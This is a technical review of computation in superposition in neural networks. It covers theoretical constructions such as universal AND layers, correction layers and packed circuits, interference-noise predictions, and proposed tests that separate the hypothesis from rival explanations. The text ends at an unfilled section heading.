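# Testing for computation in superposition in trained neural networks: predicted signatures and ways to refute them

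## The claim and the explanations it must beat

Computation in superposition is a proposed mechanism by which one layer of a neural network evaluates more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. It can work only approximately, and only on inputs for which few of the functions matter. Theorists have shown that such networks can exist, but whether ordinary training produces them, especially in large language models, is an open question. The answer matters for interpretability research, which tries to explain a trained network by analyzing its parts. If many functions share the same neurons, a researcher who inspects neurons one at a time will miss them.

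### Neurons, features and interference

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A neuron is the unit that computes one sum and applies the function to it, and its output is called its activation. The function is often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute only weighted sums of the original inputs. Each neuron applies the function once, so the number of neurons limits how much nonlinear computation a layer can do.

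A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions in the space of activations. When several features are active, the activations are the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To recover one feature, a later layer or a researcher takes a weighted sum of the activations, called a readout.

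A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, so some of their directions overlap. The readout for one feature then also picks up a little of the other active features, which is called interference. Interference stays small if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the interference in a single readout at the order of √(k/d) for random directions and k active features. With ten active features in 1,000 dimensions, the interference is about 0.1, against a signal of 1.

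Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two yes-or-no features, f1 and f2, share a single number, h = f1 − f2. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are active, in which case h is zero and both are lost. If each feature is independently active on one input in 100, both are active on one input in 10,000. A linear readout of h does much worse, because it never accounts for more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

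### Storing features and computing new ones

In that example the network produces nothing new. Two values go in and the same two come out. Computing means producing a value that no weighted sum of the inputs can supply, and the usual example is the logical AND of two features, which equals 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. As Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, point out, one neuron is enough for one AND:

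ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The sum inside the brackets is −1 when neither input is active, 0 when one is, and 1 when both are. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0 and leaves the 0 and 1 unchanged.

A layer that computes the AND of every pair of features, with a separate neuron for each pair, needs 28 neurons for 8 features and 4,950 for 100. A narrower layer must use each neuron for several pairs. For example, the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1) responds to three different pairs, and its output alone doesn't show which one is active. A readout can identify one pair only by combining this neuron with others that cover different groups of inputs.

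*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) defines computation in superposition as implementing more nonlinear functions than there are nonlinearities, on sparse inputs. In this report, a layer of N neurons computes M functions in superposition if M is larger than N and each function has a readout that stays within a stated error of the correct value on the sparse inputs. Also, none of the M functions can be a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise a single neuron with a hundred rescaled copies of its output would qualify.

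Papers use "computation in superposition" in different senses. Li and colleagues apply the term whenever many decisions read one vector that stores more features than it has dimensions. They give every decision its own output unit, so their setting has no shortage of neurons. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) reserves the term for work on overlapping inputs and calls the shortage of neurons compressed computation. *Circuits in superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024), which packs many small networks into one large one, distinguishes read-in interference, which is noise from overlapping input directions, from read-out interference, which is noise from functions that share neurons. For trained networks, the dispute is mainly about the shortage of neurons.

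Evidence that a network stores features in superposition does not show that it computes in superposition, because storage can take far fewer neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for a broad class of tasks, including pairwise logic, computing m outputs takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons. Representing m features can take as few as log m. For a million features, constant factors aside, computation would need thousands of neurons and representation only tens. A model might therefore store a very large number of features and still compute no more functions per layer than it has neurons.

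### Why the result can only be approximate

Each of the N activations in a layer is a function of the input, and every linear readout is a weighted sum of those N functions. If a researcher defines readouts for more than N linearly independent target functions, some of the readouts must therefore be inexact.

On each of the 28 inputs with exactly two of the eight features active, one of the 28 ANDs equals 1 and the other 27 equal 0. A table of the correct answers, with a row for each AND and a column for each input, is therefore the 28 × 28 identity matrix, which has rank 28 (no row is a weighted sum of the others). Readouts from 14 neurons can only produce a table of rank at most 14, or 15 if each readout may add a constant, so they cannot match the identity exactly. They can approximate it, with values well above zero on the diagonal and small errors everywhere else.

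By the same algebra, leaving constants aside, a table of rank 14 differs from the 28 × 28 identity by a total squared error of at least 14. A network that computes 14 of the ANDs perfectly and outputs zero for the rest reaches this minimum. A network that shares its neurons among all 28 can at best match it, so sharing has no advantage in total squared error on these inputs. The two networks differ in how the error is distributed across the functions.

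Shi and colleagues note that if every readout of a yes-or-no function is off by less than 1/2, a later cutoff at 1/2 restores the exact answers. But the cutoff is a nonlinear operation on each output, so it uses more units elsewhere and does not change the count for the first layer.

### Rival explanations

Suppose a trained network appears to deliver more functions than it has neurons. At least five other accounts could explain the appearance.

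The simplest alternative explanation is the naive solution, in which a network computes as many functions as it has neurons and ignores the rest. Its average error can still look fairly good. Bhagat and colleagues calculate this error for a network that should output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, with active inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. An ignored function has a mean squared error of about 0.167 when its input is active, so a network with 50 neurons that computes half the functions perfectly averages 0.083. Adding a constant offset to the ignored outputs can lower the average a little without computing anything more. The naive solution can be recognized by the spread of its errors, which fall into two groups, one near zero and one near the error for an ignored function. Sharing neurons should instead leave every function with a similar, moderate error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim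 (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, measure this spread as the standard deviation of the errors divided by their mean. The result is 1 when exactly half the functions are computed perfectly and the rest are ignored, and 0 when all the errors are equal.

Linear mixing of the inputs can also be mistaken for computation in superposition. This can happen when the training target contains an unintended linear part and the network scores well by fitting it. Bhagat and colleagues traced the apparent success of a small network, which had 50 neurons for 100 functions, to such a part. Removing the linear part should eliminate the network's advantage over the naive solution if mixing explains it, but not if the neurons jointly compute the functions.

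Another possibility is that a linear answer is good enough for the task. Newgas trained networks on pairwise ANDs and found that with ten or more of 100 inputs active, some computed roughly 0.4(x1 + x2). This gives 0.8 when both inputs are active and 0.4 when one is, so a cutoff at 0.6 classifies every case correctly even though the network has computed nothing nonlinear. A better check is to take the readout with both inputs active, subtract the two readouts with one active, and add the readout with neither. The result is 1 for a true AND and 0 for any weighted sum, with or without a constant.

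On the lookup-table explanation, each case has its own unshared neuron or entry. This is a natural candidate for memorised facts, which may have little in common. It can be tested by ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what the network loses. Removing one entry should wipe out one case and leave the others untouched, whereas removing a shared neuron should slightly damage many. The online essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes more exotic versions that memorise data by extracting individual bits from the weights or the input, somewhat like a hash map in ordinary software. These often rely on numbers too large or too small for practical hardware, so training is unlikely to produce them in that form.

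Under the dense explanation, a layer computes only a few functions, spread over all its neurons, and its many outputs are mixtures of those few. For example, the product xy equals (x + y)²/4 minus (x − y)²/4, and a ReLU layer can approximate the two squares piece by piece with many neurons. Many of these neurons respond to both x and y and look as if they serve several purposes, yet the layer computes just two functions. A hundred outputs mixed from the two squares would still contain only two independent functions. If this explanation is right, a table of outputs like the one for the ANDs has a rank far below the number of neurons, apart from noise, and the rank stops growing as a researcher adds outputs. If the neurons are instead shared among many different functions, the outputs should use most of the N dimensions available.

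A circuit can have few zero weights without its outputs being mixtures of a handful of functions. Newgas trained a layer of 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time, and found that the wiring was as dense as possible, with every neuron reading every input. Each neuron's weights took just two values, one positive and one negative (typically 0.1 and −0.25), with no visible pattern in which input got which. For any chosen pair, the neurons that give both inputs weights of the same sign form one group, and those that give them opposite signs form another. Subtracting the second group's outputs from the first's, with suitable weights, gives the AND of that pair plus noise. The grouping changes from pair to pair, so the outputs are not mixtures of a handful of functions, and the result counts in favour of sharing. Bhagat and colleagues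 use "dense solution" differently, for what their network learns when many inputs are active at once.

The last rival explanation is perhaps the most awkward, because it satisfies the definition. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable to within a small error on sparse inputs. The number of neurons their proof requires grows as one over the square of the error, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many. In Newgas's experiments with the first layer frozen at random values and only the readouts trained, the readouts followed a similar pattern. The functions can be read from such a layer, but training did not put them there and no later layer need use them. If this fully explains a trained layer, a random layer of equal width with freshly fitted readouts should perform as well.

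### Why polysemantic neurons are not enough

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated features, and such neurons are common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to label the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 using GPT-4. Only 5,203 received a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance in their activity. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, since with more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature.

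A simple rotation would also produce polysemantic neurons. If two features drive two neurons with activations (f1 + f2)/√2 and (f1 − f2)/√2, both neurons respond to both features. But the two feature directions are at right angles, and adding the activations and dividing by √2 returns f1 exactly, with no interference. Shi and colleagues conclude more generally that polysemantic responses depend on the choice of coordinates, while the overlap between feature directions does not.

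The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives training some reason to align features with individual neurons. But this pressure is weak when features are sparse, because two features that share a neuron are rarely active together and so rarely cause an error. A layer can therefore have polysemantic neurons even if it has fewer features than neurons. Even a firm demonstration that features outnumber dimensions would show only that the layer stores features in superposition, not how many functions it computes.

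### What makes a signature a test

A signature is an observable pattern that the hypothesis predicts. It tests the hypothesis only if at least one rival explanation predicts something different and some possible result would count against the claim. Polysemantic neurons don't meet the first condition, because rotated features also produce them. A successful probe (a readout that a researcher fits to the activations) doesn't meet it either. A probe that detects an AND in a trained model may be using information that is also present in a random layer, or applying a cutoff to a sum of the inputs.

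The experiment on linear mixing meets both conditions. Bhagat and colleagues reasoned that a network computing in superposition should still beat the naive solution after the linear part was removed from the target. The network they tested did not beat it on sparse inputs, so the hypothesis failed a test it could have passed, at least for that network.

A test of this kind excludes only the rival explanations that predicted a different outcome. Errors spread evenly across all functions rule out the naive solution, but a linear mixture that served every output equally well would also produce them. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the lowest, where some decoder finds a trace of the feature, to the highest, where an account correctly predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. Evidence from the lower levels does little to rule out the random-neuron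 explanation. Ruling it out requires a comparison with untrained layers, or an intervention showing that the network's own later computation depends on the function.

The whole claim depends on the number of functions a network computes. In a toy task the experimenter chooses the functions and can count them, but researchers have to estimate a language model's features from activations or weights, so their count depends on what they accept as a separate function.

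## How the theoretical constructions compute with shared neurons

A theorist who designs a network by hand knows how many functions it computes and can trace how the neurons compute each one. The basic test case is the universal AND task, which is to compute the AND of every pair of m yes-or-no features when at most k are active at once.

### The universal AND

Hänni and colleagues build a layer of N neurons for this task in three steps.

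1. They connect features to neurons at random. Each possible connection has weight 1 with probability p and weight 0 otherwise.
2. They give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron then outputs the number of its connected features that are active, minus one, or 0 if none are active.
3. To read the AND of one pair, they average the outputs of all neurons connected to both features.

Each neuron in that average computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), except that other active features may also connect to it and raise its output. Suppose exactly k features are active, and let j be the number of active features outside the pair that connect to a given shared neuron. Averaged over the random connections, the readout is as follows.

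| State of the pair | Output of a shared neuron | Average readout | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 1 + j | 1 + (k − 2)p | 1 |
| One active | j | (k − 1)p | 0 |
| Neither active | j − 1, or 0 if j is 0 | about k(k − 1)p²/2 | 0 |

The errors are always positive, because an extra active feature can only raise a neuron's output. The paper's bounds are looser than these averages. They are of order k²p when at least one of the pair is active and k³p² when neither is.

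With 1,000 neurons and p = 0.1, each feature connects to about 100 neurons and each pair shares about 10. If one feature of the pair is active along with two features outside it, the readout is about 0.2 instead of 0, because each outside feature connects to a given shared neuron with probability 0.1. If both features of the pair are active along with one other, the readout is about 1.1. With 100,000 neurons and p = 0.01, a pair still shares about 10 neurons, but the readout in the first case falls to about 0.02.

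Individual errors can be larger than the average. Because the readout averages only ten neurons, a single chance connection adds 0.1 to it. In the larger layer, the readout in the first case is exactly 0 about 82 percent of the time and roughly 0.1 or more the rest of the time. The number of shared neurons also varies from pair to pair. In either layer, about 20 of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 features would share no neuron.

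The proof sets p to (log m)²/√N to cover every pair on every sparse input. Each pair then shares about (log m)⁴ neurons, and the required width is of order (log m)⁸/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed. Li and colleagues point out that the width needed for a small error averaged over all the ANDs does not depend on the number of features, so a low average loss is weaker evidence than a small error on every AND.

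The required width grows very slowly with m, but it is already large for a million features. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log m)⁸ is then about 25 billion. Using one neuron per AND would take 500 billion neurons. Allowing an error of 0.1 multiplies the 25 billion by 100, giving 2.5 trillion, which is more than the layer without sharing needs. So, ignoring constant factors, the formula guarantees no saving at this size. The 1,000-neuron layer described above does far better than the guarantee on typical inputs, but it fails on some pairs.

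The same design can compute ANDs of more inputs. For three features, the bias becomes −2, and p must be larger so that every triple shares enough neurons. Any yes-or-no function of a few features is a weighted sum of such ANDs and the features. For example, the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two features is active, equals x1 + x2 − 2·AND(x1, x2). One layer can therefore compute any small logical circuit, but the number of neurons required grows exponentially with the number of steps in the circuit.

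### Inputs that are already in superposition

So far each feature has had its own input. Inside a network, the previous layer's output may represent features in superposition, so the value read for each feature includes interference. Even inactive features then have values slightly above or below 0 instead of exactly 0.

Suppose there are 10,000 input dimensions, 10,000 neurons and three active features, with p = 0.03. The error in reading a single feature is about √(3/10,000), or 0.017. If there are 10,000 features, each neuron reads about 300 of them, and errors with random signs add up to about 0.017 × √300 = 0.3. With 100,000 features, each neuron reads about 3,000 and the total error is about 0.95, which is large enough to make neurons fire when they shouldn't.

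In general, p cannot fall much below 1/√N, because pairs of features would then stop sharing neurons. Each neuron therefore reads at least about m/√N features, and the noise stays below the signal only while m is smaller than about N^(3/2). The layer therefore needs about m^(2/3) neurons, the figure given in the paper's abstract.

Theorem 2 of the same paper gives a smaller width of about √m, or 1,000 neurons instead of 10,000 for a million features, ignoring logarithms and the allowed error. A later corollary goes further and lets m be any fixed power of N. These results are compatible because each gives a sufficient width, and any wider layer is also sufficient. But the noise count above does not give a width as small as √m for the sparse design. The appendix argument for √m switches off all but √m of the inputs, so it does not cover the theorem's case.

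The corollary covers that case with a different design, in which the neurons have dense random weights. Each neuron applies its weights directly to the activations rather than reading a list of features, so only the active features contribute to its sum. The m^(2/3) figure still matters because it reappears in networks with many layers.

### Why errors build up, and how correction layers work

The universal AND computes an output for every pair of features, so a network cannot apply it repeatedly. One round turns 1,000 features into 499,500, and a second would produce about 125 billion. For deeper circuits, Hänni and colleagues therefore compute only a chosen list of about m ANDs per layer. They give each pair its own random set of neurons and connect each feature to the sets of all its pairs. A feature that belongs to very many pairs would create too much interference, so they first split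 the list into balanced parts.

The other obstacle is that errors can grow from layer to layer, because each neuron adds up many slightly wrong outputs from the previous layer. If every layer tripled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would reach 0.81 after four layers.

To prevent this, the readings need to stay close to 0 or 1, with a gap in between. A cutoff that separates active from inactive is not enough, because the two cases may lie arbitrarily close together. For example, consider points (x, y) in a square around zero, with the features "x is positive" and "y is positive". A straight line separates the two cases of each feature, but no single ReLU layer makes the AND of the features separable by a cutoff on a weighted sum of the layer's outputs, because those outputs can change only so fast as a point crosses the line.

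The correction layer restores that gap. It takes in noisy readings of m features and writes the same features out again in a cleaner form:

1. Each feature gets a random set of about √(N/k) neurons, with a random sign, +1 or −1, at each of them.
2. Each neuron adds up the signed readings of its features. Without noise the sum would be a whole number, almost always between −2 and 2, since few features are active.
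3. A staircase function rounds the sum. It is flat within 1/3 of each whole number and rises steeply in between. Eight ReLUs are enough to build it.
4. The next layer reads a feature by averaging its neurons, each multiplied by its sign.

If the noise on every neuron is below 1/3, the rounding removes it. The new readings still have an error of about √(k/N), because the sets of different active features overlap. But this error is the same for any incoming error below the limit, so it does not accumulate. Without the random signs, the errors of the sparse universal AND would add up instead of partly canceling, because they are all positive.

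Correction fails if the noise exceeds 1/3, or if one neuron receives three or more active features with the same sign. Each neuron receives about m/√(kN) features, so the earlier noise count applies again and gives a limit of about N^(3/2) features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could emulate a circuit a million features wide by alternating AND layers with correction layers, which would take twice as many layers as the circuit has.

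Adler and Shavit use a different construction, in which inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition and thresholds restore exact values after each stage. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares the two and notes that this one raises the capacity from about N^(3/2) to nearly N². Features that influence few outputs use dedicated groups of neurons, while those that influence many share a common code. The basic version allows only two active inputs, and each additional one more than doubles the resources required.

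### Which results have proofs

Hänni and colleagues argue for some of their theorems more fully than for others. The widths below omit constant factors and, except in the first row, logarithms.

| Result | Neurons per layer | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| All pairwise ANDs, separate inputs | (log m)⁸/ε² | Short proof with routine probability steps |
| All pairwise ANDs, inputs in superposition | √m/ε² | Sketch, with an appendix argument that covers fewer inputs |
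| All pairwise ANDs, random weights | 1/ε² | Long proof, for inputs of nearly equal length |
| One correction layer | m^(2/3) | Proof in the appendix |
| Circuits with many layers | m^(2/3)·k² | Sketch |

Shi and colleagues describe the last result as a proof sketch with draft supporting material, which seems fair. In the appendix, the sentence on splitting a list of ANDs into balanced parts is unfinished. A lemma meant to handle inputs of different lengths is partly notes, including a reminder to check a bound.

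These gaps barely weaken the case that one layer can compute in superposition, because the first design is simple enough to check by hand. The claim about many layers depends more on the unfinished parts, but Adler and Shavit's separate construction supports it.

### Packing whole networks into a larger one

Bushnaq and Mendel, at Apollo Research, extended the idea from ANDs to arbitrary small networks, or circuits. They pack T circuits into one large network and assume that only k of them receive a nonzero input at a time. They copy each neuron of a small circuit to about log N random positions in a large layer of N neurons. Several circuits share each neuron in the large layer, so some copies will have the wrong value when another circuit is active. The average over all copies is still close to correct if most of them are unaffected.

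Without sharing, a layer of N neurons can fit N/d circuits, each d neurons wide. Sharing neurons raises this to about N²/(k·d²), ignoring logarithmic factors. For N = 10,000, d = 10 and k = 10, that is 100,000 circuits instead of 1,000. The number of weights sets this limit, because the large network's weights must hold all the information in the circuits' weights.

*Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) reports that the original analysis contained a mistake, and that its errors grow too fast over several layers. An inactive circuit has activations near zero, but its weights still process signals that leak in from active circuits, and some of the result returns to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. If all neurons let this noise through, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Td/N) per layer. That factor is above 1 whenever the circuits together have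 more neurons (Td) than the large layer (N), which is the purpose of packing them.

In the revised design, a small disturbance must leave an inactive circuit's neurons below the ReLU threshold, where they output zero. Noise can then pass only through neurons that active circuits are using. The design also lets any two circuit neurons share at most one large neuron, and it reshuffles the assignments at every layer so that the same circuits don't keep disturbing one another.

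With these changes, the error in an active circuit at layer l is about √((l − 1)kTd²/N²) from the second layer on. For N = 10,000, d = 10, T = 10,000 and k = 5, this is about 0.22 at layer 2 and 0.5 at layer 6, ignoring constant factors. If the worst errors must also be small, T can be at most about N²/(k²d²), up to logarithmic factors.

The largest errors first appear in the second layer. In the first layer, the designer can avoid most of the noise by choosing how to embed the inputs, and a trained network could do the same. Toy experiments with a single layer therefore put little pressure on a network to learn noise suppression. In preliminary experiments with one-layer networks, Linsefors found that the circuits connected sparsely to the neurons only when she added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer.

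*Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up to that work, tests the revised design with hand-coded weights. The network has 1,000 neurons per layer and holds 557 circuits of four neurons each, about twice as many as would fit without sharing. If a yes-or-no indicator switches a circuit on, the circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector once in each of five layers. The average active circuit did better than guessing the mean for the first three rotations, or the first four when only one circuit was active. With two circuits active, the first rotation was the only one for which every circuit beat that baseline.

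The errors also grew faster than the formula predicts. Once they were large enough to switch on neurons that should have been silent, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on others. In a comment on the results, the author says the framework works when Td²/N² is below 0.004. For these circuits and this width, that means fewer than 250 circuits, the number that fit without sharing. If the same threshold held at 10,000 neurons, the limit would be 25,000 circuits, ten times the number without sharing. The formula may well be right for very wide networks, but at small widths it predicts much better results than the test showed.

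### Random layers already contain the ANDs

All these designs use weights chosen for a purpose, but the random layer of Hänni and colleagues doesn't need them. Its readout for a pair of inputs adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for those inputs have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the rest, and rescales the result, much like the readout in the network that Newgas trained.

Suppose only the two features of the pair are active, the neurons have no biases, and the weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign then output about 0.80 on average, compared with about 0.33 for neurons whose weights have opposite signs and partly cancel. If only one of the two features is active, the sign of the other's weight doesn't affect the output, so both groups average about 0.40 and the difference is zero. The difference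 is also zero if neither feature is active.

The remaining error is random and shrinks as the layer grows. With one active feature, the rescaled readout is typically off by about 0.1 for 1,000 neurons and 0.01 for 100,000. The difference between the groups shrinks when more features are active, so the correct scaling depends on how many are active. The full theorem therefore assumes inputs of nearly equal length. The paper proposes two extra layers to bring other inputs to that length.

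Even an accurate probe for the AND of two features is not evidence that the model learned to compute it. The best weighted sum of the two inputs, ½(x1 + x2) − ¼, already comes within 1/4 of the correct answer in every case. A probe with a smaller maximum error shows that a nonlinear step has taken place, provided that the layer's input held the two features only linearly. But a random layer provides such a step for every pair of features, including pairs that have no role in the model's task.

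Hänni and colleagues suggest that this might explain a 2024 finding by the researcher Sam Marks, who could recover the XOR of arbitrary features from language models. If the ANDs are available before training, a network may only need to learn which ones to read.

### Signatures of the constructions

Some signatures follow from the shortage of neurons alone, so any network that computes in superposition must show them. One is that accuracy depends on sparsity. If each of 1,000 features is active on a random half of all inputs, 1,000 neurons can capture on average only about 0.2 percent of the variance in the nonlinear parts of the 499,500 pairwise ANDs. A network of this size can therefore compute all of them accurately only on inputs with few active features.

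Other signatures arise only when the computation continues over several layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq argue that such a network needs to suppress noise. They also predict, more tentatively, that each circuit will use a small share of the neurons, because every connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. They do not predict that few neurons will be active, because two ReLUs can form a step that is flat on both sides, which blocks noise even while both neurons are active.

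The remaining signatures belong to particular designs, and training need not reproduce any of them. Newgas's networks learned dense connections for the universal AND. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on a different task and found that each feature used a small set of neurons. The absence of one of these design-specific signatures is evidence only against the design that predicts it. The absence of a necessary signature would refute the general claim. Finding a necessary signature does not show that the network learned it, because a random layer also has every necessary signature that applies to a single layer.

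| Signature | Status |
|---|---|
| Accurate readouts for more independent functions than there are neurons | Necessary |
| Neurons that contribute to several functions, and functions that need several neurons | Necessary |
| Errors that grow when many features are active at once | Necessary |
| A limit on unrelated functions set by the information the weights can hold | Necessary |
| Suppression of small errors by a nonlinear step | Necessary over many layers, but not in a single layer |
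| A small share of the neurons for each function | Tentative prediction for several layers |
| Largest errors from the second layer on | Packed circuits with freely chosen input directions |
| Weights of 0 or 1, a bias of −1 and errors that are always positive | Sparse universal AND |
| Readouts that depend on whether two weights have the same sign | Random layers |
| Separate correction layers that round to whole numbers | Deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues |
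| Few active neurons on any input | Packed circuits that use single ReLUs to block noise |

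## Interference noise: the predicted pattern and the measurements

Every construction so far produces noisy readouts, and the theory predicts how large the noise should be and how it should change with the input. Researchers can measure both in a trained network. But a network that only stores features in superposition is also noisy, so measuring the noise can test for computation only if storage alone would produce different noise.

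### The noise law

Shi and colleagues split a linear reading of one feature into the signal from that feature, cross-talk from other active features, and a residual from anything else in the activations. The noise law, √(k/d) for k active features in d dimensions, applies to the cross-talk.

The predicted interference noise comes from the overlaps between random directions of length close to 1. These overlaps have mean zero and a typical size of 1/√d. The reading of an inactive feature is a sum of k such overlaps, which partly cancel because their signs are random.

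*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution of the readings. For a given input, the readings of inactive features follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and a standard deviation close to √(k/d). The readings of active features scatter around 1 by about the same amount. The total number of features, m, doesn't appear in the formula.

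With 2,500 dimensions, the noise is 0.1 for 25 active features and 0.2 for 100. Suppose there are 100,000 inactive features, and a feature counts as active when its reading exceeds 1/2. Noise of 0.1 then causes a false detection on about one input in 35, while noise of 0.2 causes about 620 per input. The number of features, m, still matters because more inactive features give more chances for a reading to cross the cutoff.

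A simple test of the law is to raise the number of active features, k, and check whether the noise grows as the square root of k. In a trained network, the residual complicates this test. Li and colleagues show that independent content with squared length v² raises the variance of a reading from k/d to (k + v²)/d. If v² is 75 in the example above, going from 5 to 25 active features raises the noise only from 0.18 to 0.20, while the simple law predicts a rise from 0.04 to 0.10. Plotting the squared noise against k is therefore better, because the points should lie on a straight line with slope 1/d and the unread content only moves the line up.

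The law holds closely for random codes. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports the average squared error of linear readings for 24 combinations of width and number of active features, with widths from 32 to 128 dimensions and eight features per dimension. The error was always between 0.97 and 1.01 times k/d.

A trained network could depart from the law if features that tend to be active together also have overlapping directions, because their contributions would then add up instead of canceling. In the worst case, where someone picks the active features to line up with one readout, the interference grows in proportion to k. A departure from the law would be evidence against random directions, but it would not show whether the network computes anything. A good fit wouldn't show that either, because the law's derivation involves no nonlinear step.

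### Gates that fail together

Li and colleagues then consider many decisions that depend on the same noisy readings. They attach a threshold unit to every pair of features. Each unit adds the readings of its two features and fires if the sum exceeds a cutoff. Without noise the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so a cutoff of 3/2 computes the AND of the two features. The units share only the stored vector.

Suppose three active features have readings of 1.1, 0.95 and 0.8, and one inactive feature has an unusually high reading of 0.6. Adding the inactive feature's reading to each of the other three gives 1.7, 1.55 and 1.4. The first two sums are high enough to make their gates fire wrongly, and both errors come from the same bad reading. With 1,000 active features, one bad reading could cause hundreds of errors.

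The required width therefore depends on what "correct" means. It could mean that the expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero, or that the probability of any wrong output goes to zero. The first implies the second, but not the reverse, because a rare case can contain enough errors to keep the expected number from going to zero.

The difference follows from the noise law. The largest of m normal readings is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, where log is the natural logarithm. A gate with one active feature has a sum near 1 and misfires if noise adds another 1/2. If k is small compared with m, misfires come mainly from the largest inactive reading, so no gate misfires as long as √(2 log m) × √(k/d) stays below 1/2. This requires a width d above about 8k log m.

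An error count instead treats each gate separately. The noise in a sum of two readings is √2 times the noise in one reading, which doubles the required width to 16k log m. This standard needs more width because it counts cases where the active and inactive readings are both moderately high. Such cases are rare for any one pair, but there are very many pairs.

Inactive features vastly outnumber active ones, so false alarms are the main risk, and the best cutoff is closer to 2 than to 1. As the cutoff approaches 2, the allowance for noise doubles from 1/2 to 1, which reduces both figures by a factor of four.

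| Standard of correctness | Cutoff | Width if log k is much smaller than log m | Width if m = k⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors near zero | 3/2 | 16k log m | 20k log m |
| Almost always no error | 3/2 | 8k log m | 18k log m |
| Expected number of errors near zero | Best | 4k log m | 13.3k log m |
| Almost always no error | Best | 2k log m | 12.5k log m |

The last column follows from the paper's full formulas, which also account for extreme readings among the active features. The gap between the two standards nearly disappears in that column, so the ratio of eight between the largest and smallest widths holds only in the limit. The choice of cutoff still matters. Simulations used 1,024 active features, m = k⁴ and a width about a third above the predicted transition. The best cutoff gave a fully correct output on 3,984 of 4,096 draws, while a cutoff of 3/2 did so on only 2.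 Each draw used new random directions and a new random input.

If the inputs can be chosen after the directions are known, a cutoff of 3/2 requires a width of order k² log m. At the other extreme, keeping the average fraction of wrong outputs small requires only a width much larger than k.

### What average accuracy hides

In one case from the same simulations, 1,024 features were active out of about 1.1 trillion, in 273,387 dimensions. At least one output was wrong in 85 percent of draws, and the expected number of errors was 427. Because there are about 6 × 10²³ pairs, the expected fraction of wrong outputs was only about 7 in 10²².

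The fraction is so small because nearly all pairs contain no active feature, and their gates almost never fail. A layer that always outputs 0 would be wrong only on the 523,776 pairs whose features are both active, or about 9 in 10¹⁹. In a narrower simulated layer of 164,032 dimensions, no draw was fully correct, and the expected number of errors was about 2.5 million, more than for the layer that always outputs 0. Its average accuracy was still nearly perfect.

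The average number of errors in a sample can also be misleading. At a width of 369,072, the sample of 4,096 draws gave an estimated mean of 0.063 errors per draw (standard error 0.011), while the exact calculation gave 0.327. The sample missed some of the rare draws that contain very many errors. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often the whole output is correct and how many errors a failing draw contains.

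Errors that occur together show that many functions depend on shared readings, but they don't show whether those functions share neurons. If each feature is only read on its own, both standards of correctness need the same width to first order, because no two decisions share a reading. The required widths differ when many gates reuse the same readings. However, a researcher could attach such gates to any stored vector, including a random one.

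### A proposed audit of learned layers

Li and colleagues turn this pattern into a test for trained networks. If every gate adds two feature readings and applies the same cutoff, there is no need to check each pair. All the gates are correct on an input exactly when three conditions hold:

1. The two largest inactive readings add up to no more than the cutoff.
2. The largest active and largest inactive readings add up to no more than the cutoff.
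3. The two smallest active readings add up to more than the cutoff.

In the example with active readings of 1.1, 0.95 and 0.8, the second condition fails because 1.1 + 0.6 is above 1.5. For 1,000 features, checking five readings replaces checking 499,500 pairs. The result is exact for any directions, learned or random. Even when every output was right, the distance to the nearest violation shows how close the layer came to failing.

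To audit a learned layer, a researcher would first fit one reading direction per feature, plus shared weights and a shared cutoff, to the network's readouts. The error of this fit measures how far the layer departs from the assumed form. The researcher would then predict which inputs fail and compare the predictions with the observed failures. Li and colleagues propose doing this in toy networks, because their features are known. They leave the experiment to future work and report no results from a trained network.

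The audit could clearly fail, but it tests a particular mechanism. In the dense networks that Newgas trained, the readout for a pair depends on whether a neuron's weights for the two inputs have the same sign. A sum of two separate feature directions cannot represent this dependence, so the fit would probably be poor. A poor fit would be evidence against the assumed form of the readouts, but not against computation in superposition. A good fit would be evidence for separate gates that each apply a cutoff to stored features.

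### The minimum possible cross-talk

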